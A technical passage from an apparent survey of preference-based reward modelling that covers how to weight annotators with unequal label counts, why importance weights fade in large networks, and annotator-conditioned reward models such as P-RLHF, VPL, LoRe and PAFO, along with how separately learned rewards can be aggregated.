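People with very few labels need separate treatment. If a fourth rater joins and makes one comparison, equal weighting gives that one label a quarter of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 322 to 16. Dropping such people causes bias if their preferences differ from those of the other raters. A gentler rule increases each person's weight with their number of labels up to a threshold, say 50, and then holds it constant. The original three raters still count equally, the newcomer counts a fiftieth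 as much as each of them, and the effective sample size returns to 322.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

All this assumes that the model has to compromise between annotators. A large network may be able to fit every training label, in which case the weights matter less as training continues.

Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed this with image classifiers in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights clearly affected predictions early on, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). For each weighting, they combined networks trained from nine random seeds into one model by majority vote. On average, 82% of these differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in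 their seed.

The explanation comes from earlier theory on linear models. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, training can reduce the loss further by scaling up the model's outputs. As the outputs grow, the decision boundary moves towards the position farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed a formal account for deep networks.

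Weights affect a reward model more reliably when annotators judged the same responses. If annotators disagree about the same pair, the reward gap that minimizes the loss depends on their weights however long training lasts, as in the three-rater example. If every comparison involves different responses, a large model can score each chosen response far above the rejected one. All the losses then approach zero, and multiplying some of them by 16 changes little. This is more likely with PRISM, which has one annotator per prompt, than with the prompts in Community Alignment that many people share. Disagreement spread across separate items doesn't prevent it. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the image labels, the weights still had little effect because the network memorized the flipped labels.

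Stopping training early preserves the effect of the weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the two large classes by step 40 but the two small ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes how soon the network learns each distinction but not where training ends.

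Reward model training often stops early. InstructGPT's reward model tended to overfit after one epoch. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four. Weights should therefore have some effect in a typical run, but the size of that effect depends on when the run ends. The developer should check each annotator's loss at several checkpoints.

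In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons they could not identify. As they point out, this gives a developer no principled way to set the strength of the effect, because an annotator's influence would depend on a penalty chosen for other reasons. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) likewise notes that the size of the effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

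Another option is to freeze most of the network and train only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights do work in this setting but have to be larger than the ratio of shares. Let $\pi$ be the smaller class's share and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. Under squared loss, with each class normally distributed, the weight that equalizes the two error rates is

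$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

For $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this gives a ratio of 7, compared with the usual 4. If $\delta$ is greater than $2\pi$, no weight equalizes the errors. The formula applies to classes rather than annotator groups, so reward modellers can use it as a warning but not to set exact weights. A reward head with 4,000 input features trained on 10,000 comparisons has $\delta = 0.4$, which would mean that no weight could equalize the errors for a group with 15% of the data.

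Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling a class, which discards some of its examples, changed the network's predictions when weighting did not. Stromberg and colleagues, however, found that weighting beats subsampling when data are limited. The findings differ depending on whether the model can fit all the training labels. Weighting is better for short runs or for training a last layer with plenty of data, and subsampling is safer if a large network will train for many epochs.

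### Weighting by reliability

Equal weighting gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead weights annotators by how reliable they appear. The method assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference (A, B or a tie) and estimates how often each annotator gives each label under each true preference. It alternates between inferring the true preferences from the labels and updating these estimates until they converge. An annotator's reliability score is their average probability of giving the correct label.

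Training then uses the inferred preferences and leaves out the inferred ties. It multiplies the DPO loss on each remaining pair by a weight that rises with agreement among reliable annotators. With the scaling coefficient at 1, the weight is 0.88 if five equally reliable annotators all agree and 0.51 if they split three to two.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two of its variants. They measured how often each model's responses beat those of GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Of the 36 scores, 32 improved, 15 of them significantly, and the other four fell by at most 1.1 points. With DPO on MultiPref, the Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%, below plain DPO, and removing only the weights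 on the loss lowered it to 45.4%.

Most of the gain therefore came from changing and removing labels. Simple vote counting classed 12% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, while the reliability method classed 29% that way and discarded them. Many of the discarded comparisons presumably reflected real disagreement. The benchmarks cannot show whether some groups lost out, because they report a single win rate against one standard of quality.

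Like the reliability models in the previous section, this one can mistake minority opinion for error. Suppose three annotators prefer concise responses and two prefer detailed ones. On pairs that differ in length, the method will tend to infer that the concise response is truly better and count the other two annotators as wrong. If the scores end up at 0.9 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, the majority's share of the vote rises from 60% to 73%. The pair then looks less contested than it was, so its training weight also increases. Huang and colleagues describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary and do not claim that one answer is objectively correct, but the calculation still gives lower scores to annotators who regularly disagree with it.

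Lack of data can also lower the score. On MultiPref, most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record instead, which means a "reliability" score for a position may combine labels from many people.

It is fairer to compare each annotator's answers with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting responses that show no stable preference when the same question is repeated, while keeping stable disagreement for methods that can represent it. They also point out that these checks can miss differences in interpretation. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent but will be judging something different from a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". This problem calls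 for clearer instructions, since changing either person's weight won't fix it.

Developers can also learn weights from a small trusted dataset. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* adjusts the weight of each comparison so that the reward model does better on this target data. When the target data was science, mathematics and coding comparisons, the test loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557. The method also reduced the weight of comparisons from suspected bots, and weights learned on a model with 0.5 billion parameters still helped one with 7 billion. Because the method takes the actual training run into account, it is less prone to the fading described above. However, the people who labelled the target data would decide whose preferences count, so they would need to be the intended mix of people. One version computes weights from only the text of the prompt and responses, so it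 cannot give different weights to two people who disagree about the same pair.

### Duplicate responses and duplicate accounts

Near-duplicate responses cause a distortion that weights on people do not correct. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting the responses separately to correct it. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

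In their example, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third response is added, the two together have a weight of 0.42. If every response counted equally, their share would rise from a third to a half. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with their weighting, a sufficiently close copy has only a small effect on the learned rewards, provided that people value similar responses similarly and the data reflect their true choice rates.

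In a test with simulated annotators who judged descriptions of Paris, adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the topic that the standard method rewarded most from romance to art, whereas the weighted method's average rewards stayed roughly the same. The test covered only one prompt, and the theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, which real datasets seldom have. A developer can multiply these weights by weights on people, but the resulting increases in variance multiply too. If the two sets of weights are unrelated and each halves the effective sample size, together they reduce it to a quarter.

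Duplicate accounts are harder to handle, because weighting each person equally in practice means weighting each account equally. If rater 1 divides the 800 comparisons among four accounts, there appear to be six annotators, and rater 1 controls four sixths of the weight. With sixteen accounts of 50 comparisons each, rater 1's share is 89%, more than the 80% rater 1 had under pooling.

An annotator can gain weight by splitting their work across several accounts under any rule that gives less than double the weight for double the work. Splitting has no effect under pooling, because only the total number of comparisons matters. Square-root weights reduce the incentive to split compared with equal weights, and a minimum count makes extra accounts take more work, but no rule based on counts alone can both equalize annotators and remove the incentive. Fixed group shares limit the damage to one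 group, provided that annotators cannot misreport their group.

The solution has to come from recruitment, for example through identity checks or one payment account per person. It would be risky to copy the method for near-duplicate responses and reduce the weight of annotators who make near-identical choices, because this would penalize the many honest people who agree with each other.

### What equal counts leave unequal

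Two annotators with equal total weight can still have unequal influence if the comparisons they labelled differ in difficulty. Close pairs have larger gradient factors, so someone who received mostly close pairs has more effect on the reward model per comparison, although these effects partly cancel if their choices move the model in opposite directions.

Differences in consistency also remain. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models them with a parameter that is like $\beta_a$ in the previous section and equals 1 for an ideal annotator. Suppose two people share a true reward gap of 2 in favour of A. The one with a parameter of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and the one with a parameter of 0.25 chooses it 62% of the time. With equal weights, the model learns a gap of 1.1 instead of 2.

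Weights also cannot restore the strength of preferences, which the comparisons never recorded, and they still leave everyone with the same reward function.

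## Predicting each annotator's reward separately

A reward model can give people different reward functions by taking the annotator as an extra input. Its shared layers, called the backbone, turn a prompt and a response into a list of numbers. An annotator-conditioned reward head then turns those numbers into a reward that depends on whose judgement the model is predicting.

The designs differ in how much of this calculation people share. In the formulas below, $h(x,y)$ is the backbone's output, a vector of $D$ numbers.

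### Four designs, from least to most shared

The simplest design gives every annotator a complete output layer of their own:

$$r_a(x,y) = v_a^\top h(x,y).$$

Each person has $D$ weights, so $A$ people need $AD$ weights. The idea of predicting each annotator separately comes from classification. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model to predict how each of 18 annotators would label social-media posts for hate speech. They compared a model with one head per annotator on a shared backbone with 18 separate models. On individual annotators' labels, the shared model had an F1 score of 63.2, compared with 60.9 for the separate models. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The shared model also trained in 22 minutes instead of 158.

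Those annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each. The results were weaker on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for emotions. Twenty-nine of them had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and some heads had no positive example of an emotion. A majority vote among the heads beat a model trained on majority labels, but only on two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 people, the vote beat that model on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

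Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested clustering annotators who agree and giving each cluster one head. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tried this on several subjective labelling tasks and found that it outperformed both majority-vote training and modelling each annotator individually. However, the annotators who label the most still count the most within each cluster.

P-RLHF, the method in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, shares the output layer too. The model receives a learned vector, or embedding, for the annotator along with the text:

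$$r_a(x,y) = r(x,y,\,e_0 + o_a).$$

The generic embedding $e_0$ is common to everyone, and the offset $o_a$ captures how annotator $a$ differs. Embeddings of $d$ numbers need $(A+1)d$ parameters in total. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe a training loss that uses each comparison twice:

$$-\alpha \log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x,\, e_0+o_a) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x,\, e_0).$$

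The first term fits the annotator's own reward, and the second fits the generic embedding to everyone's comparisons.

Variational preference learning (VPL), from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), stores no trained parameters for individuals. An encoder network $q$ reads a set $C_a$ of the person's past comparisons and computes a code $z_a$, which a second network $R$ combines with the backbone's output:

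$$r_a(x,y) = R\big(h(x,y),\, z_a\big), \qquad z_a = q(C_a).$$

The number of parameters therefore doesn't depend on the number of annotators. As in other variational autoencoders, training adds noise to the codes and penalizes them for deviating from a common distribution. Sometimes the second network minimizes the loss by ignoring the codes, which turns the model back into a pooled one. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure, known as posterior collapse, in simulated control tasks.

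The last design shares the most. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train $K$ basis rewards that everyone shares and describe each person by how much weight they put on each:

$$r_a(x,y) = w_a^\top V(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{a,k}\,V_k(x,y).$$

If the basis rewards are linear in the backbone's output, the model needs $KD$ shared parameters and $K$ weights per person, which cannot be negative and must add up to one. With $K=1$, everyone has the same reward, so LoRe is pooled training. With $K=2$, the three-rater example needs one basis reward that favours A and another that favours B. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* allows negative weights, so one basis reward can serve both sides with weights of opposite sign. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of linear combination and estimates a new user's weights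 from 10 responses. In its human evaluations, the personalized output beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time.

### What 20 comparisons per person can estimate

Suppose 1,000 annotators make 20 comparisons each and the backbone outputs 4,096 numbers, as in Bose and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the number of parameters to estimate in each design, excluding the backbone and any layers that process the embeddings. The VPL figures use the network sizes from those experiments.

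| Design | Trained numbers per person | Per comparison by that person | Shared numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per annotator | 4,096 | 205 | 0 | 4,096,000 |
| Embedding, as wide as $h$ | 4,096 | 205 | 4,096 | 4,100,096 |
| Embedding, 64 numbers | 64 | 3.2 | 64 | 64,064 |
| VPL | 0 (the encoder computes 512) | 0 | 2,359,808 | 2,359,808 |
| LoRe, $K=5$ | 5 | 0.25 | 20,480 | 25,480 |

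A full head can fit any 20 choices if the 20 comparisons are linearly independent. Even if an annotator tossed a coin each time, the head would match all 20 labels, but it couldn't predict the annotator's other choices better than chance. Five weights on a fixed basis can match at most 10,072 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of 20 choices, or about 1%, by a standard counting result for linear classifiers. A good fit with five weights is therefore evidence that they describe a real preference.

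The wide embedding has as many parameters as a full head but a better starting point. If training keeps the offsets small, predictions for a person with few labels stay close to those for the generic user instead of being arbitrary.

Even LoRe is short of data here, because the 20,000 comparisons must determine 20,480 shared numbers. It therefore relies on a backbone that already represents the qualities people disagree about. A small $K$ merges different tastes, while $K=50$, the largest value Bose and colleagues tried, would give each person more weights than comparisons.

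### How the designs perform

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model, with VPL, and with PAL, which describes each person as a mixture of prototype users. They tested each model on new comparisons from people in the training data and from newcomers. Each newcomer supplied 9 comparisons for Personal-LLM, 50 for TL;DR and about 4 for PRISM. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | People | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
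|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, most varied users | In training | 86.3 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 94.3 |
| | New | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons each | In training | 63.2 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| | New | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | In training | 64.0 | 64.6 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| | New | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The Personal-LLM result favours LoRe because the dataset's users are simulated, and their rewards are weighted averages of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. On TL;DR, which real people labelled, LoRe beat the pooled model by only 2 to 3 points. The 10-point gain for newcomers in PRISM is harder to explain, since four choices give little information about a person's weights. Part of that gain may come from a better shared basis rather than from personalization.

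Separate models do much better when each person supplies a lot of data. Dong, Hu and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets with only five to eight users each and thousands of comparisons per user. Training a reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and P-RLHF improved on it by up to 6%. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. On TL;DR, where the five most active annotators agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time, nearly all methods performed about equally well.

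One simulated user in their version of Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The individual model captured this user's preferences, but the pooled model did not, and P-RLHF captured them only partly, although it had the highest average accuracy.

### Why separate heads do not equalize influence

P-RLHF's difficulty with this user has a general explanation. If the loss averages over all comparisons, its gradient with respect to the shared parameters $\phi$ is

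$$\nabla_\phi L = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\nabla_\phi L_a,$$

where $L_a$ is annotator $a$'s average loss. Rater 1 still supplies 80% of the weight in this sum, even with a head of their own. The head decides how to use the backbone's output, but the shared layers decide which qualities of a response appear there. If they don't register formality, no head can reward it.

This problem disappears if the backbone is frozen and each person has a full head. Each head is then estimated separately, so multiplying one person's loss by a constant does not change the head that minimizes it. But the less data people have, the more the model needs to share across them.

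The shared layers can be trained with per-annotator normalization, just as a pooled model can. LoRe already does this, because its loss averages over each person's comparisons before summing across people. The version in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* instead sums the loss over all comparisons, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues do over labels, so prolific annotators have more influence on what the shared parts learn.

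Giving each person equal weight still leaves small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose 60 people prefer concise responses, 30 prefer detailed ones and 10 prefer formal ones, but a basis can represent only two of these preferences. If the model predicts a group's choices at 50% probability, its loss on them is ln 2, or about 0.69. Doing this for the formal group adds at most 0.07 to the average loss, compared with 0.21 for the detailed group, so training will tend to leave out the smallest group's preference.

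### PAFO: distilling specialist models into one

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tried to correct this imbalance. They found that personalized reward models were more accurate for users whose preferences were common, and set out to help the others without harming the majority. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a personalized model on everyone's data. This model, which builds on P-RLHF and also reads examples of the user's past choices, serves as the majority's specialist.
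2. Continue training copies of it on the minority groups' data to produce minority specialists.
3. Train one final model, starting from a minority specialist, to match the right specialist on every comparison.

The third step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. If $m_T$ is the reward margin from the specialist for that user's group and $m_S$ is the final model's margin, the loss is

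$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{BT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T),\,\sigma(m_S)\big)\big],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two probabilities match. A specialist that gives the chosen response a 70% chance therefore pulls the final model towards 70%, while the recorded label pulls it towards 100%. Developers need group labels for training, but the final model needs only the user's identifier and past choices.

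All the groups in the experiments were simulated. For Personal-LLM, Zhao and colleagues created 100 users, nearly all of whom closely followed one of ten reward models. They measured how often other users would agree with each user's choices and called the 15 users with the least agreement the minority. For DSP, a dataset of responses in different styles, they created 500 users with fixed tastes. Of these, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% a business style, and 5% each a literary, entertainment or ordinary style. The last three groups formed the minority. Every user had 20 training comparisons, so the experiments test the effect of rare preferences, not of unequal labelling.

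| Accuracy (%) | Pooled | P-RLHF | Reweighting | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, minority | 56.67 | 70.33 | 73.33 | 75.00 |
| Personal-LLM, majority | 87.88 | 89.29 | 90.12 | 91.06 |
| DSP, minority | 31.47 | 69.67 | 72.73 | 74.47 |
| DSP, majority | 78.76 | 78.40 | 76.38 | 78.72 |

The pooled model scores 31.47% on DSP, well below chance, because it learned the majority's preferences. The rejected response in each pair came at random from the other four styles. A model that ranked styles purely by popularity would be right on a quarter of the minority's comparisons.

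Most of the improvement over pooling came from conditioning on the user. P-RLHF alone accounts for 13.7 of PAFO's 18.3-point gain for the Personal-LLM minority and 38.2 of its 43.0-point gain on DSP. When Zhao and colleagues added reweighting to personalization, accuracy rose by about 3 points for each minority. On DSP, majority accuracy with reweighting was 2.4 points lower than the pooled model's, whereas PAFO left it almost unchanged.

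PAFO's advantage over reweighting is less certain. The Personal-LLM minority has 300 test comparisons, so the difference between 73.33% and 75.00% is five comparisons, and each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted only mildly, with weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for minority comparisons, which raise a 15% minority's share of the loss to at most 19%. Equal shares for the minority and majority would take a weight of 5.7. The experiment shows that PAFO competes well with light reweighting, but it didn't test PAFO against weights large enough to give the two groups equal influence.

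Some forms of conditioning also failed. VPL's accuracy was 50.33% for the Personal-LLM minority and 30.91% for the DSP minority, both below the pooled model's. Specialists trained further on minority data reached 86.67% and 82.73%, but their accuracy for the majority fell to 74.47% and 49.41%. PAFO kept only about 29% and 37% of the specialists' advantage over P-RLHF on minority comparisons. On Personal-LLM, PAFO was still about 4 points more accurate for users whose preferences had 10 percentage points more support, compared with 5 points for P-RLHF.

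These results come from invented users with stable tastes. A developer working with real annotators would first have to identify the minority groups, and misidentifying them would produce specialists for the wrong people.

### Newcomers

Most users of a language model never appear in its training data, so a personalized reward model needs a way to learn about new users. With LoRe, the developer keeps the basis fixed and fits only the new user's $K$ weights.

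Suppose one basis reward favours concise responses and another favours detailed ones. A newcomer judges 20 pairs, and in each the concise response is 2 points ahead on the first basis reward and 2 points behind on the second. If the newcomer puts weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second, their reward gap is $2w - 2(1-w) = 4w - 2$. Choosing the concise response 14 times out of 20 implies a gap of ln(14/6), or 0.85, which gives $w = 0.71$ with a standard error of about 0.12. With five pairs, the standard error would double. Pairs with the same gap on both basis rewards would not help estimate $w$, so the precision of the estimate depends on which pairs the newcomer judges as well as how many.

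The other designs adapt less easily to new annotators. A full head has to be trained from scratch for each one. VPL can compute a code immediately, but Kalra and colleagues point out that its encoder needs a fixed number of comparisons. Bose and colleagues found that extra comparisons from new annotators barely improved VPL's or PAL's predictions for them but kept improving LoRe's.

P-RLHF has no built-in procedure for newcomers. Dong, Hu and colleagues tested two simple substitutes on people with 30 to 300 comparisons. One borrows the reward model of the most similar existing user, and the other briefly fine-tunes the pooled model. Borrowing was only slightly better than the pooled model. Both substitutes did much worse than Group Preference Optimization (unrelated to group robust preference optimization), which trains a network to infer preferences from a few examples and came close to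 the accuracy of individual models trained on the full data. In the PAFO experiments, however, Group Preference Optimization scored only 34.00% for the Personal-LLM minority, so a method that adapts well on average may still predict poorly for people with rare tastes.

A fixed basis also prolongs the influence of the original annotators. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes keeping the basis for years and fitting new people's weights as society's values change. This takes much less work than retraining, but the weights can only combine tastes that the first group expressed. If nobody in that group cared about formality, 20 comparisons from a newcomer who does will not add it. A developer can detect the problem by checking whether predictions for newcomers stay inaccurate as they supply more comparisons.

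### Missing identifiers

All four designs require knowing which comparisons came from the same person. When P-RLHF has no identifier for a user, it uses the generic embedding. Training fits that embedding to everyone's comparisons, so the user's predicted reward is close to the pooled reward, with the same implicit weights. The weighting methods in the previous section therefore still matter for anonymous users.

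Kalra and colleagues show how to learn a basis without identifiers. Their method represents each recorded choice as the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected options. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since some people will want more of a quality and others less. To serve a new user, it asks a few questions and gives direction $i$ the weight

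$$k_i = \frac{\exp(\bar\ell_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\bar\ell_j)},$$

where $\bar\ell_i$ is the average log-probability of the user's answers if direction $i$ were their reward.

Because the formula uses an average, extra answers make the weights less noisy but no more concentrated. If a user always follows one direction by a margin of 2, that direction gets 88% of the weight and its opposite gets 12%, whether the user answers five questions or 500.

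The method predicted new users' choices better than VPL in simulated driving and robot-control tasks. A developer still needs identifiers to give people equal weight. The basis can also leave out rare preferences, because common patterns of choice contribute most to the variation that principal component analysis picks up.

### Privacy

Predicting a person's judgements means keeping a model of their opinions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that this is especially sensitive in small pools of annotators and in tasks such as labelling hate speech, where annotators might not want to be linked to their labels. They recommend that dataset builders release individual labels only in anonymized form and with consent. Dong, Hu and colleagues call for strong safeguards before anyone deploys personalized models.

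The designs expose different information. VPL needs a person's past comparisons to compute their code, and PAFO puts examples of past choices directly into the model's input. Once LoRe has fitted a newcomer's few weights, it needs only those weights, so the developer could delete the newcomer's comparisons. The weights are still personal data if they remain linked to an account. Deleting an annotator's head or weights also doesn't remove what the shared layers learned from that person.

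One head per group reveals less about individual annotators than one head per annotator, if the groups are large. But separate heads are meant to help people with rare preferences, and often only a few annotators share such a preference, so their group would be small.

### A reward for each person or one for everyone

Once the model can predict each person's reward, the developer still has to decide what the policy should maximize. One option is to give each user responses that score well under their own predicted reward, which doesn't require a separate language model per user. Bose and colleagues describe training one policy for each of LoRe's $K$ basis rewards and using the user's weights to combine them when generating a response. With $K = 5$, five policies could serve 1,000 people.

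Personal rewards can conflict with other aims of training. When Dong, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a general reward model to individual users, its performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% on the two simulated datasets, though it stayed largely stable on TL;DR. They also warn that personalization could reinforce people's biases and deepen political polarization. A developer may therefore want to keep some parts of the reward the same for everybody.

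The other option is to combine the personal rewards into one decision. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* treats selected personal reward models as a jury. The language model proposes several responses, each reward model ranks them, and a voting rule chooses the winner. The developer can see and change whose reward models are on the jury, whereas the weights in a pooled model are implicit.

In the three-rater example, a majority vote picks B by two to one, but an average of the three rewards could pick either response. Because each rater always chose the same way, their reward gaps have no upper limit, and the head with the largest gap could decide the result.

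## Putting separately learned rewards on a common scale

To average several groups' rewards, or to find the group with the lowest reward, a developer has to compare rewards that were fitted separately. Preference comparisons alone don't put these rewards on a common scale, because they don't determine the zero point of each group's reward, and they determine its unit only if everyone's choices are equally noisy.

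### Why comparisons leave the zero and the unit open

Suppose group A's rewards are 2 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, while group B's are 0 for the short answer and 1 for the long one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of A choose the short answer 88% of the time and members of B choose the long one 73% of the time. Each percentage depends only on the gap between that group's two rewards, so adding 3 to both of B's rewards doesn't change B's percentage.

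It can still change the decision. The table applies three rules: max-min, which picks the answer whose lowest group reward is highest; the plain average; and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards together.

| | Short answer (A, B) | Long answer (A, B) | Max-min | Average | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | Tie | Short | Tie |
| Add 3 to B's rewards | 2, 3 | 0, 4 | Short | Short | Short |
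| Add 3 to A's rewards | 5, 0 | 3, 1 | Long | Short | Long |
| Multiply A's rewards by 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 0, 1 | Tie | Long | Tie |

The short answer's average is 0.5 higher in each of the first three rows, because adding a constant raises both answers' averages equally. The other answer has the higher average only when A's rewards are scaled down. Rewards therefore need a common unit for averaging, a common zero for Nash welfare, and both for max-min, because it compares reward levels directly.

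The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that adding any function of the prompt to a reward doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy or any ranking within a prompt. Since the loss doesn't determine the constants, they depend on incidental details of training, and max-min could arbitrarily favour A on one prompt and B on the next. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which combined several reward models into an ensemble, calls the minimum and the median across models "meaningless" unless the models' constants match.

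If annotators compared responses to different prompts, each group's reward would have one undetermined constant instead of one for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason against such comparisons. These comparisons would still leave one constant per group undetermined, because no annotator compares their own satisfaction with someone else's.

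The unit of reward depends on an assumption about noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reading of the Bradley-Terry model, in which random noise is added to each response's reward and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The noise is assumed to have the same spread every time, and that spread sets the unit. If group A's choices were 2.5 times less noisy than the model assumes, a gap of 0.8 would produce the same 88% as a gap of 2, so the last row of the table is also consistent with the comparisons. Fang and colleagues prove that the unit remains undetermined in a model that learns the noise along with the reward. Repeating questions would not help, because consistent answers can come from strong feelings or from careful reading.

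Noise may also vary between prompts, in which case even one person's rewards would be in different units on different prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which comparisons show only which of two responses a person prefers. One language model does better on one prompt, and another does better on a second prompt. Two people can agree about which response is better on each prompt, and so make identical comparisons, but still prefer different models because they care about the prompts to different degrees.

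### Which combined rankings the data determine

Shirali and colleagues ask which ways of combining rewards avoid the problem of unknown constants. They divide people into types and write $\mathbf r(y)$ for the list of each type's reward for response $y$. A rule $f$ turns this list into one number, and it must rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons.

Adding a constant $c_u$ to each type's rewards fits equally well, so the ranking must survive every list of constants $\mathbf c$. Take two responses whose lists of rewards are $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf t$. With enough possible responses, they argue, the gap in $f$ between the two can then depend only on $\mathbf t-\mathbf s$, so for some function $g$

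$$f(\mathbf t+\mathbf c)=f(\mathbf s+\mathbf c)+g(\mathbf t-\mathbf s).$$

Setting $\mathbf c=-\mathbf s$ gives $f(\mathbf r)=f(\mathbf 0)+g(\mathbf r)$ for any list $\mathbf r$, and putting this back into the equation shows that $g$ of a sum is the sum of the $g$s. If $f$ is continuous or monotone, $g$ must be linear, so the rule has the affine form

$$f(\mathbf r)=b+\sum_u a_u r_u.$$

This excludes max-min and Nash welfare. Strictly, the argument determines only the ranking of responses, not the formula, since the exponential of such a sum gives the same ranking. Shirali and colleagues then set $a_u$ equal for everyone, whatever their type, arguing that counting people unequally would need a strong justification.

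The proof lets the constants vary but assumes the noise is known. If the noise is unknown, the average fails the same test, because whenever two types with positive weight disagree about a pair, multiplying one type's rewards by a large enough number reverses the result. Only a rule that follows a single type would pass. The objection to max-min therefore partly applies to the average too, though the average needs one fewer assumption.

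### Learning the average reward

The average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons, even if every type has the same noise. If three equally common types choose the short answer 99%, 30% and 20% of the time, it wins 49.7% of comparisons overall and its average reward is 0.79 higher than the long answer's. If all three types instead chose it 49.7% of the time, the pooled data would look the same, but its average reward would be slightly lower than the long answer's. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Procaccia and colleagues proved versions of this impossibility for particular choice models, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous choice model.

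They also show how a little information about annotators helps. Let $\Delta_u$ be type $u$'s reward gap on a pair and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap. The pooled choice probability is approximately

$$\mathbb E_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u].$$

Ordinary DPO in effect keeps only the first term. The correction adds the second, which requires an estimate of how much the types' gaps vary. The usual method of minimizing a sum of losses over anonymous comparisons cannot produce this estimate, but the developer can get it from pairs of comparisons by the same person, even without knowing anything else about that person.

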